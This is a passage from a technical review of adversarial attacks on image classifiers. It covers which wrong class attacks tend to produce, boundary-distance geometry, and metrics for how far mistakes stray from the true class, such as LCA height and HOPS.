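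But people don't judge the similarity of images by looks alone. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) compared image features with embeddings of written captions, and some of the caption embeddings predicted people's similarity judgements better than every visual feature tested. Simkova (2025), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, likewise found that judgements of natural scenes and judgements of language about them converge. These findings are encouraging for Brust and Denzler's suggestion that richer descriptions would bring semantic and visual similarity closer together. Brust and Denzler deliberately avoided measures modelled on human judgement because human ratings of "visual" similarity already include meaning.

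Vera's reanalysis of a word-learning experiment shows how far people can depart from visual similarity when they classify things. Adults saw a few pictures that shared an invented name and chose which other pictures it could apply to. They generally extended the name less readily to pictures further from the examples in a network's features. The choice of examples mattered far more for broad categories. After three examples of one narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, people extended the name to only 1.1% of the other members of the broad category. After three varied examples, such as three different animals, they extended it to 77.5%, although the average visual distance to the examples changed only modestly.

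## Which wrong class does an attack produce?

An untargeted attack may end in any wrong class, but in practice it usually ends in one of a few. This is mainly because some class boundaries lie closer to an image than others, and an attacker allowed only small changes to the image can't reach the distant ones.

### The distance to each boundary

An image with features $h$ starts to count as class $j$ instead of $y$ where the two class scores, $z_y = w_y^\top h$ and $z_j = w_j^\top h$, are equal. The gap between them is $(w_y - w_j)^\top h$. Moving $h$ in the direction of $w_j - w_y$ closes this gap fastest, and each unit of movement closes it by $\|w_y - w_j\|$. The smallest l2 change of the features that takes the image from $y$ to $j$ is therefore

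$$d_{y\to j}=\frac{z_y-z_j}{\|w_y-w_j\|}$$

Suppose that all weight vectors have length 1, that the layer adds no constant to any score, and that the image is a perfect example of its class, with $h = w_y$. If $c$ is the cosine between the two weight vectors, the score gap is $1-c$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$, which gives

$$d_{y\to j}=\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

The distance is 0.32 for two look-alike classes with a cosine of 0.8, less than half the distance of 0.71 for two classes with nothing in common ($c = 0$).

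The attacker changes pixels, though, and the network does not pass on all pixel changes equally. A faint pattern may move the features a long way in one direction, while a much more visible one hardly moves them at all. If the matrix $J$ records how each feature responds to a tiny change in each pixel value, the smallest l2 change of the pixels is roughly

$$\frac{z_y-z_j}{\|J^\top(w_y-w_j)\|}$$

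For an l-infinity limit, the sum of the absolute entries replaces the length in the denominator. A class that is far away in feature space can therefore be close in pixel space if the network is very sensitive in that direction. The estimate holds only near the original image, because $J$ changes with the image.

### Why an untargeted attack has a favourite

PGD does not search for the nearest boundary. It follows the gradient of the loss, which for cross-entropy is, in terms of the features,

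$$\nabla_h L=\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\,(w_j-w_y)$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the network gives to class $j$. Every wrong class pulls the image towards itself, with a strength proportional to its probability. Take a picture of a tulip to which the network gives 0.90 for "tulip", 0.08 for "rose" and 0.02 for the other 98 classes together. "Rose" then has four times the weight of all the others combined. A step towards "rose" also tends to raise its probability, so its lead tends to grow with each step.

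Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, derive a similar formula and conclude that untargeted attacks are in effect targeted. Their formula omits $w_y$, which doesn't change the wrong classes' relative pull. They call an image and a wrong class a "hard-class pair" when the angle between the image's features and the class's weight vector is small. They attribute the bias to "semantic similarity", but in the terms used here it is visual similarity, because the angle is a property of the network's own features.

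In one experiment, a 20-step PGD attack caused a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network to classify more than 40% of the dog images as cats. If the attack had spread all the dog images evenly across the nine wrong classes, each class would have received 11%. A training method that puts extra weight on hard pairs reduced the share classified as cats to 30.6%, still nearly three times an even share.

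### Confusions on six datasets

In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained networks on two datasets of digits (MNIST and SVHN) and four of photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet). They then attacked the networks and counted how often the networks mistook each class for each of the others.

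On all six datasets, if images of one class were often misclassified as another, the reverse was usually common too. In CIFAR-10 and STL-10 most confusions stayed among the animals or among the vehicles, and in STL-10 almost no dogs were misclassified as trucks. Tian and colleagues conclude that classes with similar semantics are easier to confuse. But in SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, the digits 6 and 8, which are similar in shape but not in meaning, were often confused.

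Their figures for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images of cats show the pattern in detail. They attacked an adversarially trained network with a variant of PGD that first sharpens the network's probabilities.

| Predicted class | Original images | Attacked images | White background, then attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 | 403 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 | 136 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 | 116 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 | 80 |
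| Bird | 43 | 82 | 72 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 | 38 |
| Any of four vehicles | 42 | 97 | 155 |

At least for cats on this network, the attack mostly produced more of the mistakes the network was already making. The number of mistakes rose from 290 to 738. Dogs accounted for 30% of the mistakes before the attack and 34% after it, and vehicles for 14% before and 13% after.

The last column shows what happened when Tian and colleagues replaced the background of every cat picture with plain white before attacking it. The network resisted the attack far more often, and the number of cats misclassified as dogs fell by almost half. Vehicle classes made up 26% of the mistakes, twice their earlier share. Most of that increase went to "airplane", perhaps because aeroplanes often appear against a pale sky. Only the backgrounds had changed, so a change in meaning can't explain the new pattern.

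In a second experiment, Tian and colleagues added coloured backgrounds to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on a uniform background, so that some digits, such as 2 and 3, shared a background and others did not. After adversarial training with a large limit of 0.5, attacks made the model confuse digits that shared a background. The effect was much weaker on unattacked images. This is the best evidence that appearance decides which wrong class an attack produces, because the experimenters assigned the colours arbitrarily. The case is artificial, however, because the background perfectly identified a small group of digits, and photographs offer no cue that reliable.

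Tian and colleagues also tested what happens when the most common wrong class is removed. In one run, the attack made the network classify 200 cat images as dogs. They removed the dogs from the training set, retrained the network and repeated the attack. The network then classified 119 of the 200 images correctly and assigned the other 81 to other wrong classes. For the 119, "dog" seems to have been the only wrong class the attack could reach. Part of the gain may also have come from the easier task, since the network had to tell apart nine classes instead of ten.

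Keeping both classes and shifting the boundary between them worked less well, because it made one class more robust and the other less. When Tian and colleagues relaxed the robustness training for dogs alone, accuracy on attacked cats rose from 26.2% to 33.6%, but accuracy on attacked dogs fell from 43.0% to 34.1%.

### Gaps between classes, and added look-alikes

If close neighbours make a class vulnerable, some classes should be much easier to attack than others. Tian and colleagues found such differences on CIFAR-10 with four training methods and five attacks. The automobile was always the most robust class and the cat the least. Under PGD, the network with standard adversarial training classified 71.6% of automobiles correctly and 25.3% of cats. Close neighbours can't fully explain these differences, since the automobile has one in the truck.

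Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured how robustness differs between ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-50 and 40 steps of PGD at an l-infinity limit of 0.03. The ordinary network misclassified 94.06% of the attacked images, and the error rates of the classes had a standard deviation of only 4.71 percentage points. After adversarial training, the error fell to 70.32% and the standard deviation rose to 15.77 points. The ordinary network's small spread is largely a ceiling effect, because an attack that succeeds on nearly every image leaves little room for classes to differ.

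They also tried marking perturbed images with an extra label entry during training. This lowered the error under attack to 32.70% but left the spread almost as wide, at 15.33 points. The 32.70% figure is somewhat suspect because it is only six points above the same network's error on unaltered images, and it needs checking with attacks other than PGD. Amerehi and Healy counted how often each class is misclassified, not which class the network predicts instead, so their results are consistent with the geometric account but don't test it directly.

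A more direct test is to add classes and see whether predictions become less stable. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretable but Fragile?* with RIVAL-10, a dataset that has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but uses images from ImageNet. A language model picked ten other ImageNet classes that were similar to the original ones and ten that were dissimilar. Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers on the original ten classes, either alone or with five or ten classes added from one of the two groups.

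They made their pictures with an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and added noise to that list rather than to the pixels. With noise of length up to 0.5, a DenseNet-161 with the original ten classes changed its prediction for 0.10% of the pictures. Adding ten dissimilar classes raised this to 0.18%, while adding ten similar classes instead raised it to 9.07%. Both enlarged tasks have 20 classes, so the number of classes can't explain the fiftyfold difference between them. The distance formula predicts this difference, because an extra class makes an image easier to move only if that class's boundary is near the image.

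This study leaves open whether visual or semantic similarity matters. The language model chose classes by meaning, but a class close in meaning to a dog or a truck usually looks like one too. The noise was also random, whereas an attacker searches for the worst change. The results report how many predictions changed, but not which classes replaced the original ones.

### Seven attacks on four ImageNet networks

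Attacks differ in how they choose the direction in which to change an image, and this affects which wrong class the network predicts. Mopuri and colleagues compared seven attacks on four ImageNet networks (CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152), using 10,000 images that the networks classified correctly before the attack.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes one large step up the gradient of the loss.
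- PGD takes many small steps.
- I-FGSM-LL also takes small steps, but towards the label that the network considers least likely, which makes it a targeted attack.
- DeepFool treats the class boundaries as flat, as in the formula above, and crosses the nearest one with as small a change as it can.
- C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, minimises a sum of the perturbation's size and a term that rewards a wrong label.
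- UAP computes a single "universal" perturbation that changes the labels of most images to which it is added.
- GD-UAP computes a universal perturbation without using any images.

All attacks except DeepFool and C&W had to keep the change to the image within an l-infinity norm of 10, presumably in brightness steps out of 255. DeepFool and C&W keep the change small but have no fixed limit.

Researchers usually report the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes. Mopuri and colleagues added three measures. The fooling rate at rank $K$ counts an attack as successful only if the original label drops out of the network's $K$ most probable labels. The other two, QI-Wup and QI-Vis, ask how unlike the old label $y_i$ and the new label $y_i'$ are, in meaning and in looks:

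$$\text{QI-Wup}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb 1\big[\text{WUP}(y_i,y_i')<0.7\big]\qquad \text{QI-Vis}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb 1\big[\text{Vis}(y_i,y_i')<0.1\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. WUP is the Wu-Palmer similarity in WordNet, and Vis is the cosine between the two classes' weights. About 95% of all class pairs fall below each threshold, so an attack that replaced every label with a random one would score about 0.95 on both.

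An image that keeps its label contributes 0 to both scores. A low score can therefore mean that the attack produced few mistakes or mild ones, so neither score measures only the severity of mistakes.

DeepFool and C&W behaved very differently from the other attacks. DeepFool almost always swapped the first and second labels, and in 10,000 images it never pushed the original label below third place. The version of C&W used here did much the same. Both attacks had high fooling rates but scored lowest on QI-Wup and QI-Vis. An attack that searches for the smallest sufficient change thus usually ends in the class the network had ranked second.

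PGD pushed the original label much further down the ranking than DeepFool. On GoogLeNet, the area under the curve of fooling rates for $K$ up to 100 was 0.83 for PGD and 0.02 for DeepFool. PGD also caused clearly more semantic and visual confusion. This fits how the two attacks work, because PGD keeps raising the loss after it crosses the first boundary, while DeepFool stops there.

The universal perturbations generally caused the most confusion of both kinds. They drive images of many classes into a few "sink" classes. When Mopuri and colleagues added UAP's perturbation to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, GoogLeNet assigned them to only 17% of the 1,000 classes. One hypothesis, from the original UAP paper, is that these classes occupy especially large regions of the space of images. Similarity can't fully explain the sinks, because a perturbation that must work for every image can't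 be tailored to the classes each image resembles. The wrong class therefore depends more on the network and the perturbation than on what the image shows.

Similarity still mattered. Mopuri and colleagues separately examined 800 images of dogs, which make up 117 of the 1,000 classes. Attacks computed for individual images often changed the prediction from one breed to another, and so did the universal perturbations, despite their sinks.

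Of the four networks, ResNet-152 had the lowest semantic confusion and the highest visual confusion. The difference may be real, but the visual score is sensitive to its threshold of 0.1, which Mopuri and colleagues set from GoogLeNet's weights and applied to all four networks. The similarity of a class pair varies little between networks, but its typical standard deviation of about 0.024 is enough to move many pairs across that threshold.

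### Where looks and meaning pull apart

In most cases the second most probable label is both visually and semantically close to the first, so the results so far are weak evidence about which kind of similarity the attack follows. Mopuri and colleagues therefore chose two images for which visual and semantic similarity differ. Both come from the DeepFool results on GoogLeNet, because DeepFool causes the least semantic confusion and a large semantic change is most surprising there.

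One of the two cases involved brain coral and jackfruit. A brain coral is a rounded mass with a grooved surface, and a jackfruit is a large fruit with a knobbly rind. Their Wu-Palmer similarity is 0.46, and the other pair's is 0.35. Both values are well below the threshold of 0.7, so both mistakes count as severe. The visual similarities are 0.23 and 0.17, and only one pair in twenty exceeds 0.1. In both cases the wrong label already ranked second before the attack. Mopuri and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned about the classes only from pictures.

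Wu-Palmer similarities in ImageNet are generally high, with half of all pairs scoring above 0.4, so brain coral and jackfruit are about as related in meaning as two classes drawn at random. The other pair is somewhat less related. Both pairs, however, are in the top 5% for visual similarity. This combination supports the explanation, though less strongly than "semantically far apart" would suggest. Two hand-picked images can show that such mistakes happen, but not how often. Mopuri and colleagues say that they are not very common.

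In the distance formula, a cosine of 0.23 puts the boundary 0.62 from a perfect example, only 12% closer than the 0.71 for classes with nothing in common. That difference is too small to determine by itself which of the 999 other classes an attack produces. The individual picture must matter as well, since a jackfruit photographed from one angle may resemble a coral more than the average jackfruit does. The formula includes this effect in the score gap, which differs from image to image, while the weights stay fixed.

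Surroundings also contribute to visual similarity. Yurts and mountains ("alp" in ImageNet) have a visual similarity of 0.137. Both appear in open landscapes with sky behind them, and a yurt's outline resembles a peak's. Eggnog and mixing bowls reach 0.25, because nearly every picture of eggnog includes a bowl or something like one. When Mopuri and colleagues attacked a picture of a mixing bowl, DeepFool changed the predicted class to eggnog. Other attacks on the same picture changed it to wool or viaduct, which look nothing like a mixing bowl.

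### Near and distant targets

Targeted attacks allow a different test of the role of similarity, because the attacker can aim at a similar class and a dissimilar one from the same image and compare the success rates. Filus and Cruz-Duarte ran this test on three ImageNet networks. For every class, they chose the most similar and the least similar other class according to WordNet, BERT, TinyLLAMA and CLIP in turn. They used five attacks: C&W, FGSM and PGD, as above; MIM, which is similar to PGD but carries momentum from one step to the next; and SPSA, which estimates the gradient by trying random changes.

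The table gives the share of images that one of the networks, EfficientNetV2-B0, classified as the target class. The first number in each cell is for the most similar target class and the second is for the least similar.

| Attack | WordNet | CLIP | BERT | TinyLLAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.03 | 0.11 / 0.01 |
| FGSM | 0.27 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.01 | 0.13 / 0.01 | 0.10 / 0.01 |
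| SPSA | 0.22 / 0.02 | 0.20 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.01 | 0.07 / 0.01 |
| MIM | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| PGD | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

With C&W, an attacker was more than seven times as likely to reach the near WordNet target as the far one, but with PGD the choice of target made no difference. The other two networks showed the same contrast between weak and strong attacks, though near targets had a smaller relative advantage under C&W. On MobileNetV2, C&W reached 46% of the near WordNet targets and 24% of the far ones.

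A weak attack such as FGSM can push an image into a class that the attacker did not choose when the target is too distant. With far WordNet targets, FGSM changed the label of 88% of the images on EfficientNet but brought only 2% to the target. C&W, by contrast, almost always either reached the target or left the label unchanged.

Class names can predict what happens to attacked pictures, probably because the nearest class in meaning usually looks similar too. The near targets from WordNet and CLIP, which agree best with the networks' own class similarities, were easier to reach than those from BERT and TinyLLAMA, which supports this explanation. So the experiment doesn't show that a network responds to meaning itself.

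The "far" targets were also not much further away than random classes in the networks' own rankings of similar classes. Filus and Cruz-Duarte scored how distant the new label was in these rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, where a randomly chosen class would average about 0.5. With WordNet's least similar targets, no combination of attack and network averaged more than 0.49. PGD hit these targets almost every time, so its scores reflect the distance of the targets themselves. The comparison between near and far targets is therefore between similar classes and arbitrary ones.

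These results fit the distance formula if one compares the distances with the strength of the attack. A weak attack, or one that stops at the first boundary, can reach only the closest classes, so similarity largely determines which wrong class it produces. On an undefended network, PGD can apparently reach almost any class from almost any image within the permitted change, so the choice of target hardly matters. An untargeted attack still tends to move the image towards a similar-looking class at first, because of how the gradient weights the classes, but the image can end up in a more distant class. Adversarial training makes boundaries harder to reach, so confusions between cats and dogs remain prominent on defended networks even under strong attacks.

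"Weak" here describes a particular set-up, not a method. Filus and Cruz-Duarte don't give the perturbation limits or C&W's settings, and Mopuri and colleagues found that C&W's results varied considerably with the learning rate. A longer or less restricted C&W attack might well reach the far targets too.

### Classes that no one can tell apart

As two classes become more alike, the boundary between them moves closer to their images. At the extreme, it passes between pictures that even people can't distinguish. Kamberov studies this case mathematically in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*. He calls two inputs Doppelgängers if a person can't tell them apart, and adversarial Doppelgängers if a classifier also gives them different labels. In one of his examples, most people can't distinguish two cat pictures, but the network MobileNetV2 labels one a tabby and the other a Persian. The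 definition doesn't use a pixel norm. Many ordinary adversarial examples don't meet it, because a person who sees both pictures notices the added noise.

His argument relies on the fact that two things can look different from each other even when each looks the same as a third. Suppose that people notice a difference in brightness only when it exceeds 2%. Lights of 100 and 101 units then look the same, and so do lights of 101 and 102.01, but after 70 steps of 1% the light is twice as bright as at the start. If a classifier calls the first light "dim" and the last one "bright", then however it was trained, its answer must change somewhere along the chain, where it gives different labels to two lights that look identical.

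Kamberov generalizes this by putting two inputs in the same group whenever a chain of Doppelgängers connects them. If there are $k$ groups, a classifier that uses $m$ labels can be free of adversarial Doppelgängers when $m \le k$, because it can give each group a single label. When $m > k$, at least one group must contain two labels, so two Doppelgängers next to each other in some chain get different labels. No robust classifier then exists, and Kamberov calls the classification problem not well defined.

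The result depends on which inputs count. If every possible grid of pixels counts, one can fade a photograph of a tulip into a photograph of a bus in steps too small to notice, and by the same argument no classifier could separate even these two classes robustly everywhere. This would matter little in practice, because the classifier's label would switch at some blurred mixture that no camera produces. For truly ambiguous classes, such as the look-alike bird species mentioned earlier, the label switches among ordinary photographs. Kamberov's upper bound on the success of such attacks is the share of inputs that have a Doppelgänger with another label. That share could be tiny for tulips and buses, but it may include almost every picture of two species that look the same.

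## How is semantic alignment measured on perturbed images?

To test whether a network under attack tends to confuse classes with similar meanings, researchers perturb test images and score how close in meaning each predicted class is to the true one. Most of the scoring methods come from work on unaltered images. Some average over only the mistakes and others over all images, and this choice can change which of two networks scores better.

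### Four scores

Suppose that a network misclassifies $M$ of $N$ images, and that in $M_{\text{out}}$ of these mistakes the predicted class lies outside the true class's group. Two common scores need only these counts:

$$\text{within-group share}=1-\frac{M_{\text{out}}}{M}\qquad\qquad \text{group accuracy}=1-\frac{M_{\text{out}}}{N}$$

The within-group share covers only misclassified images, while group accuracy covers all images and counts a tulip labelled "rose" as correct because both are flowers. Neither score measures how far outside the group a wrong label is.

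With a full hierarchy, one can use the LCA height $h$ of the true class $y_i$ and the predicted class $\hat y_i$ instead:

$$\text{mistake severity}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(y_i,\hat y_i)\qquad\qquad \text{hierarchical distance}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(y_i,\hat y_i)$$

A correct prediction has height zero, so the two sums are equal. The mean hierarchical distance is therefore the mean severity multiplied by the error rate.

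Suppose two models are tested on 1,000 images. Model A makes 100 mistakes, 50 of them outside the group, and model B makes 300, 90 of them outside. Classes in the same group have an LCA height of 1, and all other pairs have a height of 2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 100 | 300 |
| Mistakes outside the group | 50 | 90 |
| Within-group share of mistakes | 50% | 70% |
| Mean LCA height over mistakes | 1.5 | 1.3 |
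| Mean hierarchical distance over all images | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Group accuracy | 95% | 91% |

Model B makes almost twice as many severe mistakes as model A. It does better on both scores that average over mistakes only because it also makes 210 mild mistakes, compared with model A's 50, and these lower its average.

Averaging over all images causes the opposite problem. A third model with 40 mistakes, all outside the group, would have a group accuracy of 96% and a mean distance of 0.08. It scores better than model A on both measures, and most users would prefer it, but its mistakes are all severe and don't follow the groups at all. A claim about alignment therefore needs at least two numbers, such as the total number of mistakes and the number outside the group.

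The within-group share also depends on the size of the groups. If the wrong classes were random, the share would be $(g-1)/(K-1)$ for groups of $g$ classes out of $K$, or one in six for groups of five out of 25.

Attacks make these problems worse because they greatly change the number of mistakes. Two networks attacked with the same epsilon may have very different error rates, and their mistakes then come from different sets of images. Abreu and colleagues suggest that with little or no perturbation a network fails only on odd or misleading images, and that stronger attacks add mistakes on typical ones. A change in the within-group share as epsilon grows may therefore partly reflect a change in which images are misclassified. When an attack succeeds on nearly every image, $M$ approaches $N$, and the within-group share and group accuracy become almost equal. At lower error rates, it would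 be fairer to compare two networks on the images that both misclassify.

### Better scores through extra mistakes

Real networks have behaved like model B. Bertinetto and colleagues proposed two ways to train with a class hierarchy. Hierarchical cross-entropy (HXE) splits the loss by level of the hierarchy and weights the levels differently. The other method, soft labels, gives some of the label's probability to related classes. Both methods could lower the mean LCA height over mistakes, but with some loss of accuracy.

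Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, examined where the improvement came from. They trained ResNet-18 networks on tieredImageNet-H (608 varied classes) and iNaturalist-19 (1,010 species), chose the HXE and soft-label settings that most clearly reduced the average severity of mistakes, and counted the mistakes at each LCA height. These networks made about as many severe mistakes as an ordinary network but many more mild ones, which lowered the average. None of the earlier methods clearly improved on ordinary training in mean hierarchical distance over all images.

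Garg, Sani and Anand (2022) published figures in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* that show the same effect on CIFAR-100. They also tested their own method, HAF, which trains a classifier for each level of the hierarchy and pushes these classifiers to agree. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their group accuracies for the smallest groups in the hierarchy.

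| | Ordinary training | Strong soft labels | HAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in 10,000 images | 2,227 | 3,215 | 2,227 |
| Mean LCA height over mistakes | 2.35 | 2.21 | 2.24 |
| Mean hierarchical distance over all images | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Mistakes outside the group | 1,406 | 1,933 | 1,322 |
| Within-group share of mistakes | 37% | 40% | 41% |

Soft labels would rank first of the three on severity alone, but they produced the most mistakes outside the group. HAF's severity was nearly as low, and its improvement was real, because 84 fewer mistakes fell outside the group while the total number stayed the same.

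On iNaturalist-19, strong soft labels lowered the severity from 2.39 to 1.82 but more than doubled the number of mistakes, from 14,846 to 30,432. Some of the improvement was real. Group accuracy at the coarsest level of the hierarchy rose from 97.52% to 97.89%, which means about 150 fewer of the worst mistakes among some 40,700 images.

Garg and colleagues also object to the mean distance over all images, the score that Karthik and colleagues prefer, because it includes a zero for every correct prediction and so mostly tracks accuracy. LCA heights can't be compared across datasets. In tieredImageNet-H, most classes have no other class at height 1, so even their mildest possible mistake has a height above 1. Ordinary networks had a mean severity of 7.05 on tieredImageNet-H and 2.35 on CIFAR-100, but these values don't show that their mistakes on tieredImageNet-H were three times as bad.

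### Better scores without a different network

Karthik and colleagues' own remedy leaves the network alone and changes how one chooses the answer. Conditional risk minimisation, or CRM, an old method from decision theory, picks the class with the lowest expected LCA height:

$$\hat y=\arg\min_k \sum_{j} h(k,j)\,p_j$$

Suppose a network gives "bus" a probability of 0.40, "rose" 0.32 and "tulip" 0.28. In the toy taxonomy used earlier, the LCA height is 1 between rose and tulip, and 3 between bus and either flower. The expected height is 1.80 for answering "bus", 1.48 for "rose" and 1.52 for "tulip". CRM therefore outputs "rose", although "bus" is the most probable class.

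Karthik and colleagues prove that CRM never changes the top answer when one class has a probability above one half. Modern networks usually give one class a probability that high, so CRM affects their top answer very little. It has a much larger effect on the mean LCA height between the true class and the network's $k$ top-ranked classes. In Garg and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, CRM lowered this score for the top 20 classes from 3.17 to 2.18, while the error rate was almost unchanged (22.27% and 22.23%). When Karthik and colleagues randomly shuffled the classes in the hierarchy, CRM also beat the methods that train with a hierarchy.

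CRM doesn't change the network's features, so the same features produced both 3.17 and 2.18. A good score shows that the ranked list of classes follows the hierarchy, but not necessarily that the features do, because the hierarchy may have been applied only at the last step.

### Scoring the order of the classes

Another fault of the mean height over the top $k$ classes is that it doesn't depend on their order, as Sani and Anand (2025) point out in *Hier-COS*. On CIFAR-100, a list of the 20 best classes scores 2.06 whether it runs from most to least related or the reverse.

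Their alternative is the Hierarchically Ordered Preference Score, or HOPS. For each true class, they rank all classes by LCA height, with equal ranks for equal heights. Writing these ranks in the ideal order gives a list $z$. Writing them in the order of the network's probabilities gives a second list $\hat z$, and reversing the ideal list gives the worst case $z^*$. The score is

$$\text{HOPS}=1-\frac{\sum_j \eta_j\,|z_j-\hat z_j|}{\sum_j \eta_j\,|z_j-z^*_j|}$$

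where the weights $\eta_j$ are larger for positions near the top. A perfect order scores 1 and a reversed one 0.

For a picture of a rose in the six-class toy taxonomy, rose has rank 1, tulip 2, deer and wolf 3, and forest and bus 4, so the ideal list is 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4. With equal weights, the denominator is 10. A network that orders the classes as rose, bus, tulip, deer, wolf, forest produces the list 1, 4, 2, 3, 3, 4. Its differences from the ideal add up to 4, so it scores 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. A network that wrongly puts tulip before rose but gets the rest right scores 0.8. The weights determine whether a correct top prediction can score lower than a wrong one, as it does here, and choosing them is a matter of judgement. The variant HOPS@$k$ uses only the first $k$ positions, and HOPS@1 is ordinary accuracy.

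HOPS separates methods that the older scores rate as equal. On CIFAR-100, HAF and HAFrame both had a mean severity of 2.24 and a mean distance of 0.50, but HAF had a HOPS@5 of 0.41 and HAFrame had 0.72. An ordinary network reached only 0.05, and Sani and Anand's own method, Hier-COS, reached 0.76. HAFrame fixes the class weights in advance so that related classes lie close together. Hier-COS gives every node of the hierarchy its own direction in feature space, so that related classes share the directions of their common ancestors.

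These differences are large, but they may not all matter. If a photograph shows a deer in a forest, "forest" is a sensible second prediction after "deer", but HOPS penalises it because the two nouns are far apart in the hierarchy. HOPS also combines accuracy and order in one number, so under attack it would fall as soon as the true class lost first place, even if the order of the other classes stayed the same. Finally, HOPS has the same weakness as the score it replaces. When a network assigns nearly all its probability to one class, CRM ranks the other classes by their LCA height from that class, which is close to the order that HOPS rewards. An ordinary network with CRM would therefore probably score well, though Sani and Anand give no HOPS value for any method combined with CRM.

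### Does a swap show that two classes are represented alike?

Abreu and colleagues use attacks to study how a network represents classes. They assume that an attacker can more easily turn one class into another if the network represents the two similarly, so they treat frequent swaps within a group as a sign that its classes have moved closer together. The distance formula supports this assumption, since two classes with similar weights have a nearby boundary. But frequent swaps don't establish that the classes have moved closer, because an attack can swap two classes for other reasons.

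The attack's settings are one such reason. With PGD, a larger epsilon or more steps can move an image through the nearest class into another, and a different loss function can move it in a different direction. A minimum-distance attack such as DeepFool avoids much of this because it stops at the first boundary. If two classes are close in the network, they should also swap under such an attack.

Sink classes, which absorb images of many other classes, are harder to deal with. Suppose a network labels every image it gets wrong as "couch". If all classes are equally large and fail equally often, the within-group share is exactly the chance level, because the mislabelled images come evenly from all the other classes. A sink therefore pulls the share towards chance, which lowers the score for groups of classes that look alike. When the classes in a group are chosen to look unlike one another,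 an ordinary network should start below chance, so anything that scatters its mistakes will raise the score without bringing any two classes closer.

Targeted attacks on every pair of classes can distinguish a sink class from a pair of similar classes. For each image, one attacks towards every wrong class in turn and records the smallest epsilon that succeeds. This takes 24 series of attacks per image with 25 classes and 999 on ImageNet. Images from every other class reach a sink with a small epsilon, whereas images from two similar classes need a smaller epsilon to reach each other's class than to reach most others. One records the smallest epsilon because success rates at one fixed epsilon may show nothing, as with PGD in Filus and Cruz-Duarte's tests.

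Training labels can also produce swaps directly. If the label for a tulip is 0.9 "tulip" and 0.1 "bus", a network that fits it well gives "bus" nearly all the probability that doesn't go to "tulip". PGD tends to push an image toward the most probable wrong class, which here is "bus". Retraining only the last layer on such labels could produce this effect without changing the features of tulip or bus pictures, although the weights for the two classes would overlap more.

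Ruling this out requires comparing the features themselves. One simple method is to average the feature lists of each class over unaltered test images and compute the cosine between every two averages. If training has brought the classes of a group together, their cosines should rise relative to those of other pairs, and the rise should recur across several training runs. Feature similarity alone doesn't determine what an attack on the pixels will do. But if the features move closer and the smallest successful epsilon falls for the same pairs, similar representation becomes a much better explanation.

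Misleading gradients are the remaining problem. If a network is so confident that every wrong class has a probability near zero, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss nearly vanishes, and rounding errors may determine its direction. PGD may then miss a nearby class and end in a more distant one, or fail. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks by Croce and Hein, guards against this by combining several attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. It is a good check on accuracy under attack, but it finds the nearest class poorly because the wrong label depends on which attack succeeded first.

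Abreu and colleagues attacked their 2023 networks only with l2 PGD and trained some of them on labels split evenly between two classes. Their scores can show that swaps within a group became more common, but not which of these causes was responsible.

### Counting only labels that don't fit the picture

All the scores so far judge the result of an ordinary attack. Another approach is to change what counts as a successful attack. Under the usual rule, label mismatch, any label other than the original is a success. A stricter rule, semantic mismatch, requires the new label to be a wrong description of the picture. This can be decided with a threshold on similarity in a taxonomy, as in Mopuri and colleagues' QI-Wup. Their QI-Vis uses visual similarity instead. For hierarchical adversarial examples, similarly, only labels outside the true group count as successes.

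Another way to measure alignment is to ask people. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) describes an experiment in which five people judged whether the network's label suited each adversarial picture. The network's error rate was 92.04% by the dataset's labels, but 76.78% when predictions that people accepted no longer counted as errors. People thus accepted about one in six of the apparent errors, perhaps because ImageNet gives one label to pictures that often show several things.

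The result depends on how alignment is measured. In one case, the attack changed the network's label from "jeep" to "ambulance" on a picture that contained a red cross. People who saw the whole picture mostly rejected "ambulance", but people who saw only the regions that had most influenced the network accepted it. A measure based on a taxonomy would differ from both, since it would compare the two nouns without using the picture, so the red cross would have no effect.

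### A limit that depends on meaning

Another approach is to account for meaning in the limit on the perturbation, instead of judging the new label. A pixel norm treats all directions alike, but a change towards a picture of another class can alter what the image shows, while noise of the same size leaves it recognisable. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) propose projected displacement (PD), which measures how far a perturbation moves an image towards examples of other classes.

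For an image $x$, they take 50 representative training images $\tilde x$ from every other class. Each defines a direction $u$ of length 1 that points from $x$ to $\tilde x$. The threat of a perturbation $\delta$ is

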